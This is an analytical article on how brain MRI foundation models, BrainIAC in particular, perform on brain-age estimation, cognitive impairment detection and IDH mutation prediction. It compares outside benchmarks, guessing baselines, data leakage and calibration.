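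*Neuroanatomical signatures of chronotype in young adults* sets out the usual correction step by step. Researchers fit a straight line to the training data, gap = α × age + β, and subtract the line's value at each person's actual age from the predicted age. Suppose α is −0.2 and β is 10. At age 80 the line gives −6, so a prediction of 74 becomes 80. At age 20 it gives +6, so a prediction of 26 becomes 20.

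This makes the gaps easier to compare, but the corrected error is a poor measure of accuracy because the correction uses the age that the model is supposed to predict. For example, if a model predicts 50 for everyone, its gap is 50 − age. The fitted line is also 50 − age, so the corrected prediction is 50 − (50 − age), which is the person's actual age, and the corrected error is zero. In the alcohol study, the correction cut the error from 2.28 to 1.43 years, although the raw predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with age.

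Brain age is also a single number, so diseases that shrink different parts of the brain can produce the same gap, as Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026) point out in *BrainNorm*. Their alternative compares each of 218 regions with its healthy pattern at the person's age, which shows where the brain departs from normal. They also cite evidence that training a model strictly for accuracy on age can make it less sensitive to disease. This makes sense because a model that predicted everyone's age perfectly, including patients' ages, would report no gap for anyone.

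A single scan can't distinguish a brain that is aging quickly from one that has looked old since youth. *Brain-PACE* (2026) therefore estimates the pace of aging directly from repeated scans of the same person. A pace of 1 means that the brain ages one year per calendar year. The paper also gives some support to the older method, because the average pace in one test group was 1.004 when calculated from ordinary brain-age estimates and 0.995 when estimated directly.

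Another argument for the brain age gap is its stability. *Brain age gap reduction following exercise mirrors clinical improvements* reports a test–retest reliability of 0.98 (1 is perfect) for brainageR, an established brain-age program, and an average difference of 1.27 years between scans taken within a year. The same study found that the gap shrank after exercise in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, alongside clinical improvement. These findings make the gap a reasonable research measure, but they don't show that a doctor should act on one patient's gap, especially when the model has an error of six or seven years.

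### A yardstick for the error

Outside groups that tested BrainIAC on brain age found errors of about 3 to 19 years. Much of this variation comes from how widely ages vary within each test group. *Assessing the association between ADHD and brain maturation in late childhood* gives an example from another network, which had an error of 3.90 years on people aged 13 to 96 and 0.83 years on 3,317 children close in age.

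A fairer way to judge each figure is to compare it with the error from always guessing the group's average age. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyze the brain's electrical activity, reports this baseline, which ranges from 4.6 to 18.3 years across its groups. The brain MRI studies that tested BrainIAC mostly leave the baseline out, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

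If ages follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.80 times the standard deviation of the ages. If they are spread evenly, the factor is 0.87. Where a study gives no standard deviation, it can be recovered from two common measures, the root mean square error (RMSE, which gives large errors extra weight) and R² (the share of the variation in age that the predictions account for):

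standard deviation of ages = RMSE / √(1 − R²)

- **OpenBHB, a public brain-age collection.** Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, report an RMSE of 4.15 years and an R² of 0.894 for their own model, Neuro-JEPA. The standard deviation is therefore 4.15 / √0.106 = 12.7 years, and guessing the average would be off by about 10.
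- **BrainG3N's collection, ages 5 to 98.** Gulluk and colleagues report an R² of 0.954 and a mean absolute error of 4.43 years for their own encoder. If its errors follow a bell curve, the RMSE is about 5.6 and the standard deviation about 26, which puts guessing at about 21 years.
- **Pang and colleagues' group, ages 2 to 39.** One rival model in Pang and colleagues' tests, which had only eight labeled scans to learn from, reached an R² of 0.05. That is barely better than guessing, and its error was 7.75 years, so guessing must be off by about 8.
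- **UK Biobank.** Yu and colleagues give an average age of 64.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7, so guessing would be off by about 6 years.

The group in Wu and colleagues' BrainDINO study is harder to reconstruct. It pools three collections: IXI, with adults from 20 to 86; LONG579, with children of about 5, 7 and 9; and Pixar, with children of 3 to 12 and some adults. Wood and colleagues put the average age in IXI at about 48.7, with a standard deviation of 16.5. If the group had equal numbers of children and adults, the overall average would be about 28. Guessing that age for everyone would give an average error of about 21 years for the children and 22 for the adults. If between a third and two thirds of the group were adults, guessing the average would be off by 19 to 22 years. Guessing the median could do better, with an error of about 15 years if only a third were adults.

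| Test of BrainIAC | Encoder | Error (years) | Always guessing the average | Error as a share of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulluk and colleagues | Frozen, linear probe | 7.33 | About 21 | 35% |
| Pang and colleagues | Frozen, nearest neighbors | 3.14 | About 8 | 40% |
| Pang and colleagues | Frozen, linear probe | 4.05 | About 8 | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | About 10 | 55% |
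| Wu and colleagues | Frozen, small added network | 19.40 | 19 to 22 | 90–100% |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 6.76 | About 6 | 110% |

The ranking changes considerably. The 7.33-year error is a better result than the 4.05-year error, although it is larger, and the 6.76-year error is no better than guessing without the scan. Venkatesh and colleagues report an even more misleading figure. BrainIAC's error was 5.60 years on ADNI, a collection of mostly elderly people, but guessing would also be off by about 6 years there, and the model's predictions had almost no correlation with age.

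This measure is also flawed, because it makes models look better than they are in groups with a wide age range. Telling a child's brain from an 80-year-old's is easy and quickly lowers the share. *Interpretable Brain Age Prediction Using White Matter Fiber Orientation Distributions* (2026) recommends reporting the error, the correlation and the age range together.

### What else changes the figure

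The error in estimating brain age depends on people's health as well as their ages. In *Prediction of glioma-related epilepsy by Brain Age Index*, a model had an error of 3.35 years in healthy people and 15.84 years in patients with glioma. Some of the error in patients may be the effect of the disease, which brain age is meant to detect, and some may arise because a tumor makes the scan unlike any the model was trained on. Gulluk and colleagues' collection includes about 1,100 people with brain tumors and several thousand scans from people with dementia, mild cognitive impairment or Parkinson's disease. BrainIAC's error of 7.33 years on that collection would probably have been lower in healthy people of the same ages.

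New scanners also add to the error. According to *Dimensional adversity, brain-age, & mental health*, one network's error rose from 2.47 years on test scans from its developers' own collections to 3.90 years on outside scans.

The part added on top of the encoder has a smaller effect. Pang and colleagues tested two simple methods on BrainIAC's frozen features, using the same people and the same split. A linear probe had an error of 4.05 years. Nearest neighbors, which finds the labeled scans with the most similar features and averages those people's ages, giving the closest matches more weight, had an error of 3.14 years. The features evidently hold information about age that a linear formula can't extract.

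None of this explains the 19.40-year error in Wu and colleagues' test. The encoder was frozen there, but it was also frozen in the two studies where it did fairly well. A shortage of labels isn't the reason either. Increasing the labeled scans from 144 to 1,440 reduced BrainIAC's error there only from 20.26 to 19.40 years, while Pang and colleagues got an error of 4.48 years with just 128. The scans themselves were usable, since Pang and colleagues also used IXI and LONG579.

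The most likely explanation is a problem in the step that turns the encoder's features into an age. Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of small network, with the same settings, on every encoder's features, and those settings may have suited BrainIAC's badly. The scans may also have been prepared differently from how BrainIAC's inputs should be. The results by age fit this explanation. Relative to the other encoders, BrainIAC did best on people between 30 and 49, as would happen if its estimates for nearly everyone fell somewhere in the middle of the age range. Nobody has published a test that would settle the cause, so the figure of 19.40 years is weak evidence about what BrainIAC's features contain.

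### How the BrainDINO and BrainG3N studies work

Wu and colleagues froze the encoders because, they argue, retraining the whole network for every task makes it impossible to tell how much of the result comes from pretraining. Their own model, BrainDINO, learned by self-distillation from 2D slices in 20 datasets. The teacher and student networks both received two large crops of each slice, and the student also received eight small ones. The student also had to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches, which encourages the network to keep local detail. To estimate brain age, the frozen encoder processes 128 slices separately, and a small network with about 0.6 percent of the model's weights estimates the person's age from the average of the slices' features.

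BrainDINO's error with this method was 5.54 years, and the lowest error among the other encoders was 9.12 years. BrainDINO had an advantage in this test because its pretraining data included LONG579, although not the people in the test set.

Gulluk and colleagues designed BrainG3N to predict facts about patients and to generate artificial scans. They pretrained the encoder on 35,309 scans of 17,399 people, then froze it. To estimate brain age, they averaged its features across each scan and fitted ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. They did this five times, each time testing on people left out of the fitting. BrainG3N's error was 4.43 years, compared with 7.33 for BrainIAC, 8.90 for BrainSegFounder and 12.54 for MedicalNet. BrainG3N had an advantage too, because its pretraining used scans, though not ages, from the same collection as the test scans.

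They also used brain age to check the artificial scans. When they set the generator to produce brains aged 30, 50 and 70, the age model estimated average ages of 35, 54 and 76. When they used it to show how a real person's brain would look some years later, the estimated age rose by only about 27 percent of the number of years requested.

### Are frozen tests fair to BrainIAC?

Wu and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of BrainDINO on four tasks, and brain age was the only one on which fine-tuning clearly and consistently improved results. With all the labels, fine-tuning cut the error from 5.54 to 3.29 years, or by 41 percent. With a tenth of the labels, it cut the error from 7.33 to 6.24 years, or by 15 percent.

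They didn't fine-tune BrainIAC or the other rivals, so their ranking on brain age compares only the models' pretrained features. One of Pang and colleagues' comparisons is uneven for a similar reason. A network they trained from scratch reached an error of 2.68 years, lower than either result from BrainIAC, but they trained all of its weights and kept BrainIAC's frozen.

However, BrainIAC still had larger errors than other models in the two studies that allowed fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the full model on OpenBHB and got an error of 5.42 years, with an R² of 0.522. Their own Neuro-JEPA, pretrained on 1.55 million scans, had an error of 2.78 years, and a convolutional network with no pretraining had an error of 3.25 years. The comparison with the convolutional network is more damaging, since pretraining is supposed to be BrainIAC's strength. In Venkatesh and colleagues' test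 on UK Biobank, BrainIAC had an error of 6.76 years, compared with about 4.2 years for other models.

The UK Biobank result deserves some suspicion. A properly trained network should at least learn to predict the average age, so an error larger than that prediction would give suggests poor training settings as much as poor pretraining. Both groups were also presenting their own models, which developers usually tune more carefully than a rival's. Even so, the OpenBHB result is hard to dismiss, and it makes it unlikely that the frozen encoder explains all of BrainIAC's shortfall.

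Sources also disagree about BrainIAC's own published error, which Gulluk and colleagues cite as 7.51 years and Hall gives as 6.55. The two figures might come from frozen and fine-tuned versions, different amounts of training data, or different test groups, and no outside account settles which. Gulluk and colleagues treat the 7.51 years as a result from frozen features and take their own 7.33 as a sign that they reproduced the method correctly. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error depends heavily on the ages in the group, and two groups with different ages could produce similar errors by coincidence. If the 7.51 years came from a fine-tuned network instead, a linear probe would have equaled full fine-tuning on the task where fine-tuning helped BrainDINO most, which would be odd, though different test groups could explain it. Gulluk and colleagues also don't give the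 ages behind the 7.51 years, so the yardstick can't be applied to it.

Yu and colleagues at New York University estimated age with an error of 2.54 years, using a transformer whose pretraining included outlining brain structures and which then learned age from 62,890 labeled scans. Most of those scans came from UK Biobank, as did the test scans, on which the error was about 40 percent of what guessing would give. On healthy people from two outside collections, the error rose to 4.19 years. Age was also the only task in their study where pretrained transformers clearly beat a linear model that used 178 standard measurements of brain structures, such as volumes and thicknesses. They attribute this to the number of labels, since most other tasks had only dozens to a couple of thousand. Even on age, the linear model clearly beat a convolutional network.

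## Detecting cognitive impairment and dementia

Some people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) develop dementia, most often from Alzheimer's disease, while others stay stable or recover. A scan could help detect current impairment or predict later dementia. Prediction would be more useful, because doctors can already check for current impairment by testing memory and reasoning, but they have much less evidence for judging whether a patient will develop dementia in the next five years.

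### Which question BrainIAC's developers tested

Most readers would take the phrase "predicting dementia risk" in Mass General Brigham's announcement as a claim about the future. In his interview with Hall, Kann similarly spoke of the "prediction of the development of dementia" from routine scans, but he was describing what he expects such models to provide.

The developers tested whether BrainIAC could identify people who already had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a task Pang and colleagues describe as MCI classification. The Brighter Side's *Brain MRIs and AI predict brain age, cancer survival, and other diseases* reports that they separated people with MCI from healthy people in OASIS-1, a public collection of brain scans, and that BrainIAC reached an AUC of 0.88 when it trained on all the labels. The article nonetheless opens by saying that the model predicts dementia risk.

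OASIS-1 could not have supported a forecast anyway, because it is cross-sectional. It records each person at one point in time, so it doesn't show who later developed dementia. A forecasting study needs years of follow-up. In *Brain Anatomy Prior Modeling to Forecast Clinical Progression of Cognitive Impairment* (2023), for example, a network learned from 9,344 unlabeled scans, then predicted how impairment would progress in studies with 448 people. The outside tests of BrainIAC described below don't cover forecasting either.

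The label "mild cognitive impairment" (MCI) is used loosely here. Wu and colleagues tested dementia detection on 235 people from OASIS, with 135 rated non-demented and 100 demented on a clinical scale. Pang and colleagues also used 235 OASIS-1 scans, and their accuracy figures are consistent with the same split. Apparently, they labeled as MCI the same people Wu and colleagues labeled as demented. It is safest to interpret the OASIS-1 task as detecting cognitive impairment of any degree.

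### Results from other groups

Wu and colleagues ran the most careful outside test of BrainIAC for detecting cognitive impairment and dementia. They used 2,182 scans of 382 people from ADNI, a long-running study that scans its volunteers repeatedly. They kept the encoders frozen, as in their brain-age test, and averaged the AUC over five splits of the people into training and test groups.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Alzheimer's or healthy | MCI or healthy |
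|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | Brain MRI | 0.850 | 0.701 |
| DINOv3 | Ordinary photographs | 0.788 | 0.628 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.725 | 0.588 |
| BrainMVP | Brain MRI | 0.712 | 0.646 |
| BM-MAE | Brain MRI | 0.707 | 0.633 |

BrainIAC came third on Alzheimer's disease and last on mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The test group was small, so BrainDINO's score of 0.850 has a wide 95 percent confidence interval (0.754 to 0.947), but its lead over BrainIAC was statistically significant on both tasks. DINOv3 also scored higher than BrainIAC on both, even though it was trained on photographs.

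Mass General Brigham said that BrainIAC was especially good when training data were scarce, but two of three other models scored higher on Alzheimer's disease with a tenth of the training labels. BrainIAC scored 0.670, compared with 0.798 for BrainDINO, 0.699 for BrainMVP and 0.657 for BM-MAE.

Pang and colleagues got worse results on OASIS-1, with an AUC of 0.529 from a linear probe on BrainIAC's frozen features and 0.597 from nearest neighbors. In a group of 100 impaired and 135 unimpaired people, a model that guessed at random would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95 percent of tests, so the linear probe did no better than guessing and nearest neighbors did only slightly better. Nearest neighbors classified 54.9 percent of people correctly, less than the 57.4 percent that would result from answering "unimpaired" for everyone.

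A linear probe on BrainIAC scored 0.571 when trained on 64 labeled scans, slightly higher than when trained on the full training set. MedicalNet, which BrainIAC beat in tests by BrainIAC's developers, scored 0.684 with the same method, and a network trained from scratch scored 0.666.

BrainIAC did better in Wu and colleagues' test on OASIS. With a tenth of the labels, it scored 0.687, compared with 0.837 for BrainDINO. But the test group had only 40 people, 11 of them with dementia. By a standard approximation, the margin of error on BrainIAC's score is about 0.2 either way, so the result is consistent with both a nearly useless model and a good one.

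The developers may have got 0.88 on the same collection where Pang and colleagues got less than 0.6 because they fine-tuned the whole network and Pang and colleagues didn't. But fine-tuning would have to help BrainIAC far more than it helped BrainDINO, for which it made no clear difference on either ADNI task when all the labels were available. The choice of healthy people may also matter. OASIS-1 includes young adults as well as older people with and without dementia. If the developers' healthy group included young adults, a network could have done well by recognizing old brains, without detecting any impairment. Running the developers' fine-tuned version on Pang and colleagues' 235 scans, with the same splits, would do much to explain the difference.

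### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during training, which makes the model look better than it is. Dementia research is especially prone to it because the main datasets contain repeated scans of the same people.

In Wu and colleagues' ADNI data, each person has 5.7 scans on average, taken over up to three years, and the diagnosis rarely changes between visits. If researchers put a random fifth of the scans in the test set, nearly every test scan would show the same brain, with the same diagnosis, as a scan in the training set. For a person with six scans, one of which is in the test set, the chance that the other five are also there is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A network could therefore score highly by matching scans of the same person and repeating the diagnosis, without detecting any signs of Alzheimer's disease. BrainIAC might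 be particularly good at this because its contrastive pretraining rewards features that distinguish one brain from another.

Studies can avoid this problem by dividing the data by person instead of by scan, so that all of one person's scans fall on the same side of the split. Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both did this. An Alzheimer's result from a study that divided its data by scan deserves little trust, even if the score is high.

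Leakage can also happen during pretraining if the unlabeled scans include test scans. This is less serious because pretraining does not use diagnoses, but it still fits the encoder's weights to those scans, so the encoder's features may be more reliable for them than for scans from a new hospital.

Yu and colleagues left BrainIAC out of their Alzheimer's comparison because its pretraining data included several of the collections on which they tested. Their own models had learned from UK Biobank and three smaller collections, none of which was in the Alzheimer's test. The decision was sound, but it leaves the largest Alzheimer's comparison without a result for BrainIAC.

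It is unclear how much this overlap inflates scores. Pang and colleagues found that 37 of their 235 OASIS-1 scans were also in their own pretraining data. When they controlled for the overlap in one preprocessing comparison, the pattern of results held. But overlap would tend to raise BrainIAC's scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

### A linear model that matched the networks

Yu and colleagues asked whether brain MRI needs large networks at all. They gathered 18 public datasets, with more than 96,000 T1 scans from about 80,000 people, and compared four approaches on seven tasks:

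- a linear model that uses 178 measurements of the brain's anatomy
- a convolutional network trained only on the labels for each task
- a transformer pretrained by masked reconstruction on 69,878 scans, mostly from UK Biobank
- the same kind of transformer with extra pretraining, in which it learned to outline 39 brain regions

The comparison also included BrainIAC on some tasks and, on the outlining tasks, UNETR, the design that BrainIAC's developers use for tumor outlines. It included the linear model only on the diagnostic tasks and brain age, since 178 measurements can't produce an outline.

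| Task | Training set | Highest score | Lead over the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and MCI | 1,453 people | Transformer with outlining | Significant in one of eight test groups |
| Parkinson's disease | 1,572 scans | Transformer | Significant only over BrainIAC |
| IDH mutation | 1,874 scans | Transformer with outlining | Not significant |
| Epilepsy | 82 scans | Transformer | Not significant, or only over BrainIAC |
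| Tumor outlines | 1,000 patients | Convolutional network | Significant only over UNETR |
| Stroke outlines | 355 scans | Transformer | Significant only over UNETR |
| Brain age | 62,890 scans | Transformer with outlining | Clear |

The epilepsy entry is ambiguous because the paper's text reports no significant difference, while a figure caption states that the transformer significantly outperformed BrainIAC. The Parkinson's result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding on the same collection, where BrainIAC scored 0.532 and BrainDINO only 0.610. No model did well because T1 scans show little of Parkinson's.

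The linear model uses the volumes, surface areas and thicknesses of many brain regions, measured by a standard program called FreeSurfer. It weights and sums them, as a linear probe does with features. For dementia, Yu and colleagues coded healthy people as 0, MCI as 0.5 and Alzheimer's disease as 1, so that the model learned a single scale of severity. In a preliminary check on ADNI, this gave an average AUC of 0.759 over the three pairs of diagnoses, compared with 0.644 when the model treated the diagnoses as unrelated categories. The best convolutional network scored 0.760.

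The linear model scored 0.887 at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and 0.693 at telling people with MCI from healthy people. BrainIAC scored 0.725 and 0.588 in Wu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different people, and Yu and colleagues used theirs to choose their settings, which inflates the linear model's scores a little. Even so, the linear model, which is a weighted sum of measurements, did about as well on ADNI as BrainDINO and apparently much better than BrainIAC.

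One reason may be that FreeSurfer directly measures the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. According to Yu and colleagues' figures, the left and right hippocampus together make up 0.72 percent of the brain, or about 8.3 milliliters in a typical UK Biobank participant. If BrainIAC's voxels are about 9.6 cubic millimeters, as estimated earlier, the two hippocampi fill about 870 of the 885,000 voxels in its input, and losing a tenth of their volume would change fewer than 90 voxels. BrainIAC has to learn to detect this small difference from the image, and its pretraining probably discouraged it from relying on size.

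However, FreeSurfer took an average of 6.1 hours per scan to make these measurements, a step that a trained network skips. Yu and colleagues point to newer programs that measure the same structures faster.

### Are there too few labeled scans?

Yu and colleagues think the networks failed to beat the linear model on diagnosis because there were too few labels. As evidence, they cite brain age prediction, the only task with plenty of labels and the only one on which the transformers clearly won.

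The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because age and diagnosis differ in more than the number of labels available. A person's age is known exactly, but two doctors may disagree about whether someone has MCI. Some people with impaired memory also have brains that look normal for their age, and more labels would not help a model detect their impairment from a T1 scan.

Another of the study's experiments gives a hint about this. Yu and colleagues trained their best transformer once on ADNI, which has 1,817 people, and once on NACC, a more varied collection with 4,926. They then tested both versions on the same six outside collections:

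| Test collection | Trained on ADNI | Trained on NACC |
|---|---|---|
| MIRIAD | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| OASIS-2 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| AIBL | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| OASIS-1 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OASIS-4 | 0.646 | 0.650 |

The larger collection helped a lot on OASIS-1 and slightly on OASIS-3, and it made almost no difference on the other four. This suggests that doubling or tripling the labels wouldn't be enough. The explanation could still be right, since tens of thousands of labeled scans might be enough even if a few thousand aren't.

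### What a positive result would mean

Suppose a hospital runs an MCI detector on every older patient who has a brain scan for some other reason. The detector's usefulness depends on its sensitivity (the share of impaired patients it flags), its specificity (the share of unimpaired patients it clears), and the prevalence of impairment (the share of all these patients who are impaired).

If 10 percent of patients have MCI and a test has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, then among 1,000 patients it correctly flags 80 of the 100 with MCI and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 without it. Of the 260 positive results, 69 percent are false.

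These assumptions are generous. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, 80 percent for both measures corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, the figure reported for BrainIAC's own test. The same conversion gives the sensitivity and specificity for the AUCs in Wu and colleagues' MCI test:

| AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
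|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (BrainIAC, developers' test) | 80% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 0.70 (BrainDINO, ADNI) | 65% | 65 | 315 | 83% |
| 0.59 (BrainIAC, ADNI) | 56% | 56 | 396 | 88% |

If the hospital picked patients at random, 90 percent of them would be unimpaired, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from a positive result at an AUC of 0.59.

If the hospital used a stricter cutoff to raise specificity to 95 percent, false positives would fall from 180 to 45. With an AUC of 0.88, sensitivity would then drop to about 50 percent, so the test would miss about half of the people with MCI.

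The share of positive results that are false also drops when more of the patients are impaired. In a memory clinic where half of 1,000 patients have MCI, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would give 400 true positives and 100 false ones, so 20 percent of the positives would be false. But the test would probably be less accurate there. Yu and colleagues' transformer did worst on OASIS-4, whose participants have memory complaints, much like a memory clinic's patients. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 60 percent, which would make 40 percent of the clinic's positive results false.

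## Detecting a tumor mutation without a biopsy

IDH stands for isocitrate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps cells turn sugar into energy. A mutation in the IDH1 or IDH2 gene makes the enzyme produce 2-hydroxyglutarate, a substance that healthy cells contain only in traces. As 2-hydroxyglutarate builds up, it interferes with the enzymes that remove chemical tags from DNA, which can leave genes switched off and keep cells from maturing.

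Patients whose glioma has an IDH mutation usually live longer than patients whose tumor has the normal, or wildtype, gene. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification uses IDH status to define the main types of adult glioma. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 462 patients at two hospitals in Chongqing, China, for *Explainable volumetric deep learning from contrast-enhanced T1-weighted MRI for preoperative IDH prediction*. All 243 wildtype tumors were grade 4, the most aggressive grade, compared with 31 of the 219 mutated ones.

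The mutation also affects treatment. Vorasidenib, a drug that blocks the altered enzymes, delayed tumor growth in the INDIGO trial, and US regulators approved it in 2024, according to *IDH Mutation Assessment in Gliomas from Anatomical MRI Using Deep Learning*.

### What a scan could replace

Pathologists determine IDH status from tumor tissue. They can stain it with an antibody that detects the most common IDH1 mutation, use a PCR test for mutations at known positions, or sequence the genes, which also finds rarer mutations. Surgeons get the tissue by removing the tumor or, if they can't do that safely, by taking a biopsy. A biopsy carries risks, and the needle may miss the most informative part of the tumor.

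A prediction from MRI would be available before any operation. In *Foundation Model Based on Routine Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest using it to plan surgery, decide where and how much tissue to sample, and screen patients for clinical trials. It could also give a provisional answer when a biopsy is too dangerous. They don't think it should replace tissue diagnosis, which is sensible because pathologists need tissue to test for several other markers. Many patients will have the tumor removed whatever the model predicts, so it would probably prevent few operations.

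### Age, grade and other clues

Some mutated tumors look different from unmutated ones on MRI. One sign is the T2-FLAIR mismatch, in which the tumor is bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR. It points to a mutated tumor that still has both chromosome arms 1p and 19q. Mutated tumors also tend to take up less contrast agent.

Age is a surprisingly strong predictor of the mutation. At Zheng and colleagues' second hospital, patients with the mutation were 43 on average and those without it were 58, with a standard deviation of about 10 years in each group. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, ranking these patients by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.85. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a simple model to age and the signs that radiologists score by eye, but its AUC at that hospital was only 0.782, apparently because the weights fitted at the first hospital didn't work well at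 the second.

A network can estimate age from a brain scan, so it may partly be predicting IDH status from age. It may also be responding to how aggressive the tumor looks. A model that detected grade 4 tumors perfectly, but nothing specific to IDH, would still predict IDH status with an AUC of 0.95 at the second hospital. Such a model would be useful for typical patients, but it would fail on mutated grade 4 tumors, which are the most easily mistaken for wildtype.

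A model can also predict the mutation by recognizing where a scan came from. *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* (2025) combined data on 1,427 patients from six public collections. All 84 patients from one collection had the mutation, and none of the 480 from two others did. Given the share of patients with the mutation in each collection, a model that recognized only the source of a scan would reach an AUC of about 0.85.

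Hall reports an AUC of 0.79 for BrainIAC, lower than the estimate for age alone in Zheng and colleagues' patients, although age may have been a weaker predictor in BrainIAC's test group.

### The June 2026 benchmark

Hollet and colleagues, at Bern University Hospital, ran the broadest comparison of foundation models on this task. They used five public collections:

| Collection | Patients | With the mutation | Grade 4 |
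|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF-PDGM | 494 | 21% | 395 |
| UPENN-GBM | 515 | 3.1% | 515 |
| EGD | 467 | 33% | At least 259 |
| UTSW-Glioma | 619 | 28% | 416 |
| UCSD-PTGBM (after treatment) | 123 | 9.8% | 123 |

The study compared four image encoders. BrainIAC and BrainDINO were trained on brain MRI, MRI-CORE on MRI of 18 parts of the body, and BiomedCLIP on 15 million biomedical images paired with text. All four stayed frozen, and a linear probe was trained on each encoder's features from two scans per patient, FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1. BrainIAC processed the whole brain in 3D. The other three are 2D models, so they processed three slices through the tumor.

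Hollet and colleagues compared the encoders with two methods that use radiomics, which are measurements computed from the outlined tumor. They took 107 measurements from each scan (14 of shape, 18 of brightness and 75 of texture), or 214 per patient, and did not include age. They gave these numbers to an ordinary logistic regression and to TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data. TabPFN's developers trained it once on artificial tables. A researcher gives it the data for labeled and new patients together, and it returns a probability for each new patient without further training.

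For each of the first four collections, Hollet and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the patients, used 15 percent to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 15 percent. They repeated this with five different splits. The table gives the average AUC and the range of calibration errors across the four collections, then the calibration error on the treated patients.

| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Calibration error after treatment |
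|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.92 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.18 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.85 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.13 |
| BrainDINO | 0.82 | 0.10–0.22 | 0.26 |
| MRI-CORE | Last or near last | 0.19–0.24 | 0.31 |
| BrainIAC | Last or near last | 0.15–0.32 | 0.30 |

TabPFN's lead fits earlier research cited in the review *MRI-Based Radiomics for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Biomarkers in Gliomas*, where models built on radiomics measurements had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96. BrainIAC did worse than both radiomics methods on every collection. BiomedCLIP was the best encoder on three collections, and BrainDINO was the best on EGD, where it scored 0.889 against 0.880.

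The UPENN-GBM results deserve little weight. Only 16 patients in that dataset have the mutation, so a test group of 15 percent of the patients contains two or three of them.

Hollet and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the mutation, averaged over different cutoffs. TabPFN averaged 0.74 and logistic regression 0.68. On EGD, BrainDINO scored higher than TabPFN, 0.822 to 0.783.

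#### Moving to other patients

When Hollet and colleagues trained a model on one of the four collections and tested it on another, the AUC of the better methods usually fell by 0.05 to 0.15. TabPFN still had the highest average.

The mutation was harder to detect in the treated patients, and AUCs fell by 0.10 to 0.30. Most of these patients had already had surgery, which leaves a cavity and changes the measurements that radiomics depends on. BrainDINO (0.743) and BiomedCLIP (0.740) scored highest, but only 12 of the 123 patients have the mutation. By a standard approximation, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.74 is about ±0.17, so the new ranking could easily be due to chance.

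In *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction*, Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026) saw a similar fall with convolutional networks, from 0.94 in their own test to 0.77 on 558 treated cases. The 0.94 needs checking, because they list 112 mutated cases from UPENN-GBM, while Hollet and colleagues count 16 there.

#### Can a doctor trust the probabilities?

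If a model is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent chance of a mutation will have one. Hollet and colleagues tested this by sorting patients into ten groups by predicted probability and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the share of patients who had the mutation. BrainIAC's average gap on UCSF-PDGM was 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

Part of that error comes from the training method. Because mutations are rare, Hollet and colleagues gave the mutated cases extra weight, which pushes predicted probabilities up. They did the same for logistic regression, which ranked patients well but had calibration errors almost as large as BrainIAC's. TabPFN wasn't weighted this way. But BiomedCLIP's probe used the same weighting as BrainIAC's and had much smaller errors, so the weighting doesn't explain all of BrainIAC's error.

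#### Did the slices give the 2D models an advantage?

The 2D encoders received slices that ran through the tumor, and the radiomics methods received its outline, while BrainIAC had to find the tumor in a reduced-resolution scan of the whole brain. This difference could matter a lot. *A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.684 for a network that used only the MRI. Training that took account of the tumor raised the AUC to 0.895, radiomics to 0.917, and clinical information to 0.944.

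Other evidence is less clear. Zheng and colleagues trained one 3D transformer on whole scans and another on scans with everything outside the tumor blacked out. At the second hospital, the tumor-only version scored far higher, 0.929 to 0.788. On 65 patients from the first hospital, the whole-scan version scored higher, 0.951 to 0.795. They also chose the final classifier for each version by its score at the second hospital, which inflates the scores there. In the benchmark, MRI-CORE got the same tumor slices as BiomedCLIP and still did badly, so giving a model the tumor's location isn't enough to produce a good result.

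### A test on 92 patients

Wu and colleagues used UCSF-PDGM alone, training on 360 patients and testing on 92. In the test set, 73 patients had wildtype tumors and the other 19 were "non-wildtype", a group that includes some patients whose IDH status is unknown or unusual. For simplicity, we can assume that all 19 have the mutation.

A model that predicts "no mutation" for everyone is right about 73 of the 92 patients, or 79 percent, but misses all 19 mutations. A model that detects 15 of the 19 mutations and correctly rules out a mutation in 58 of the other 73 patients has the same accuracy, yet is much more useful. This is why researchers report the AUC.

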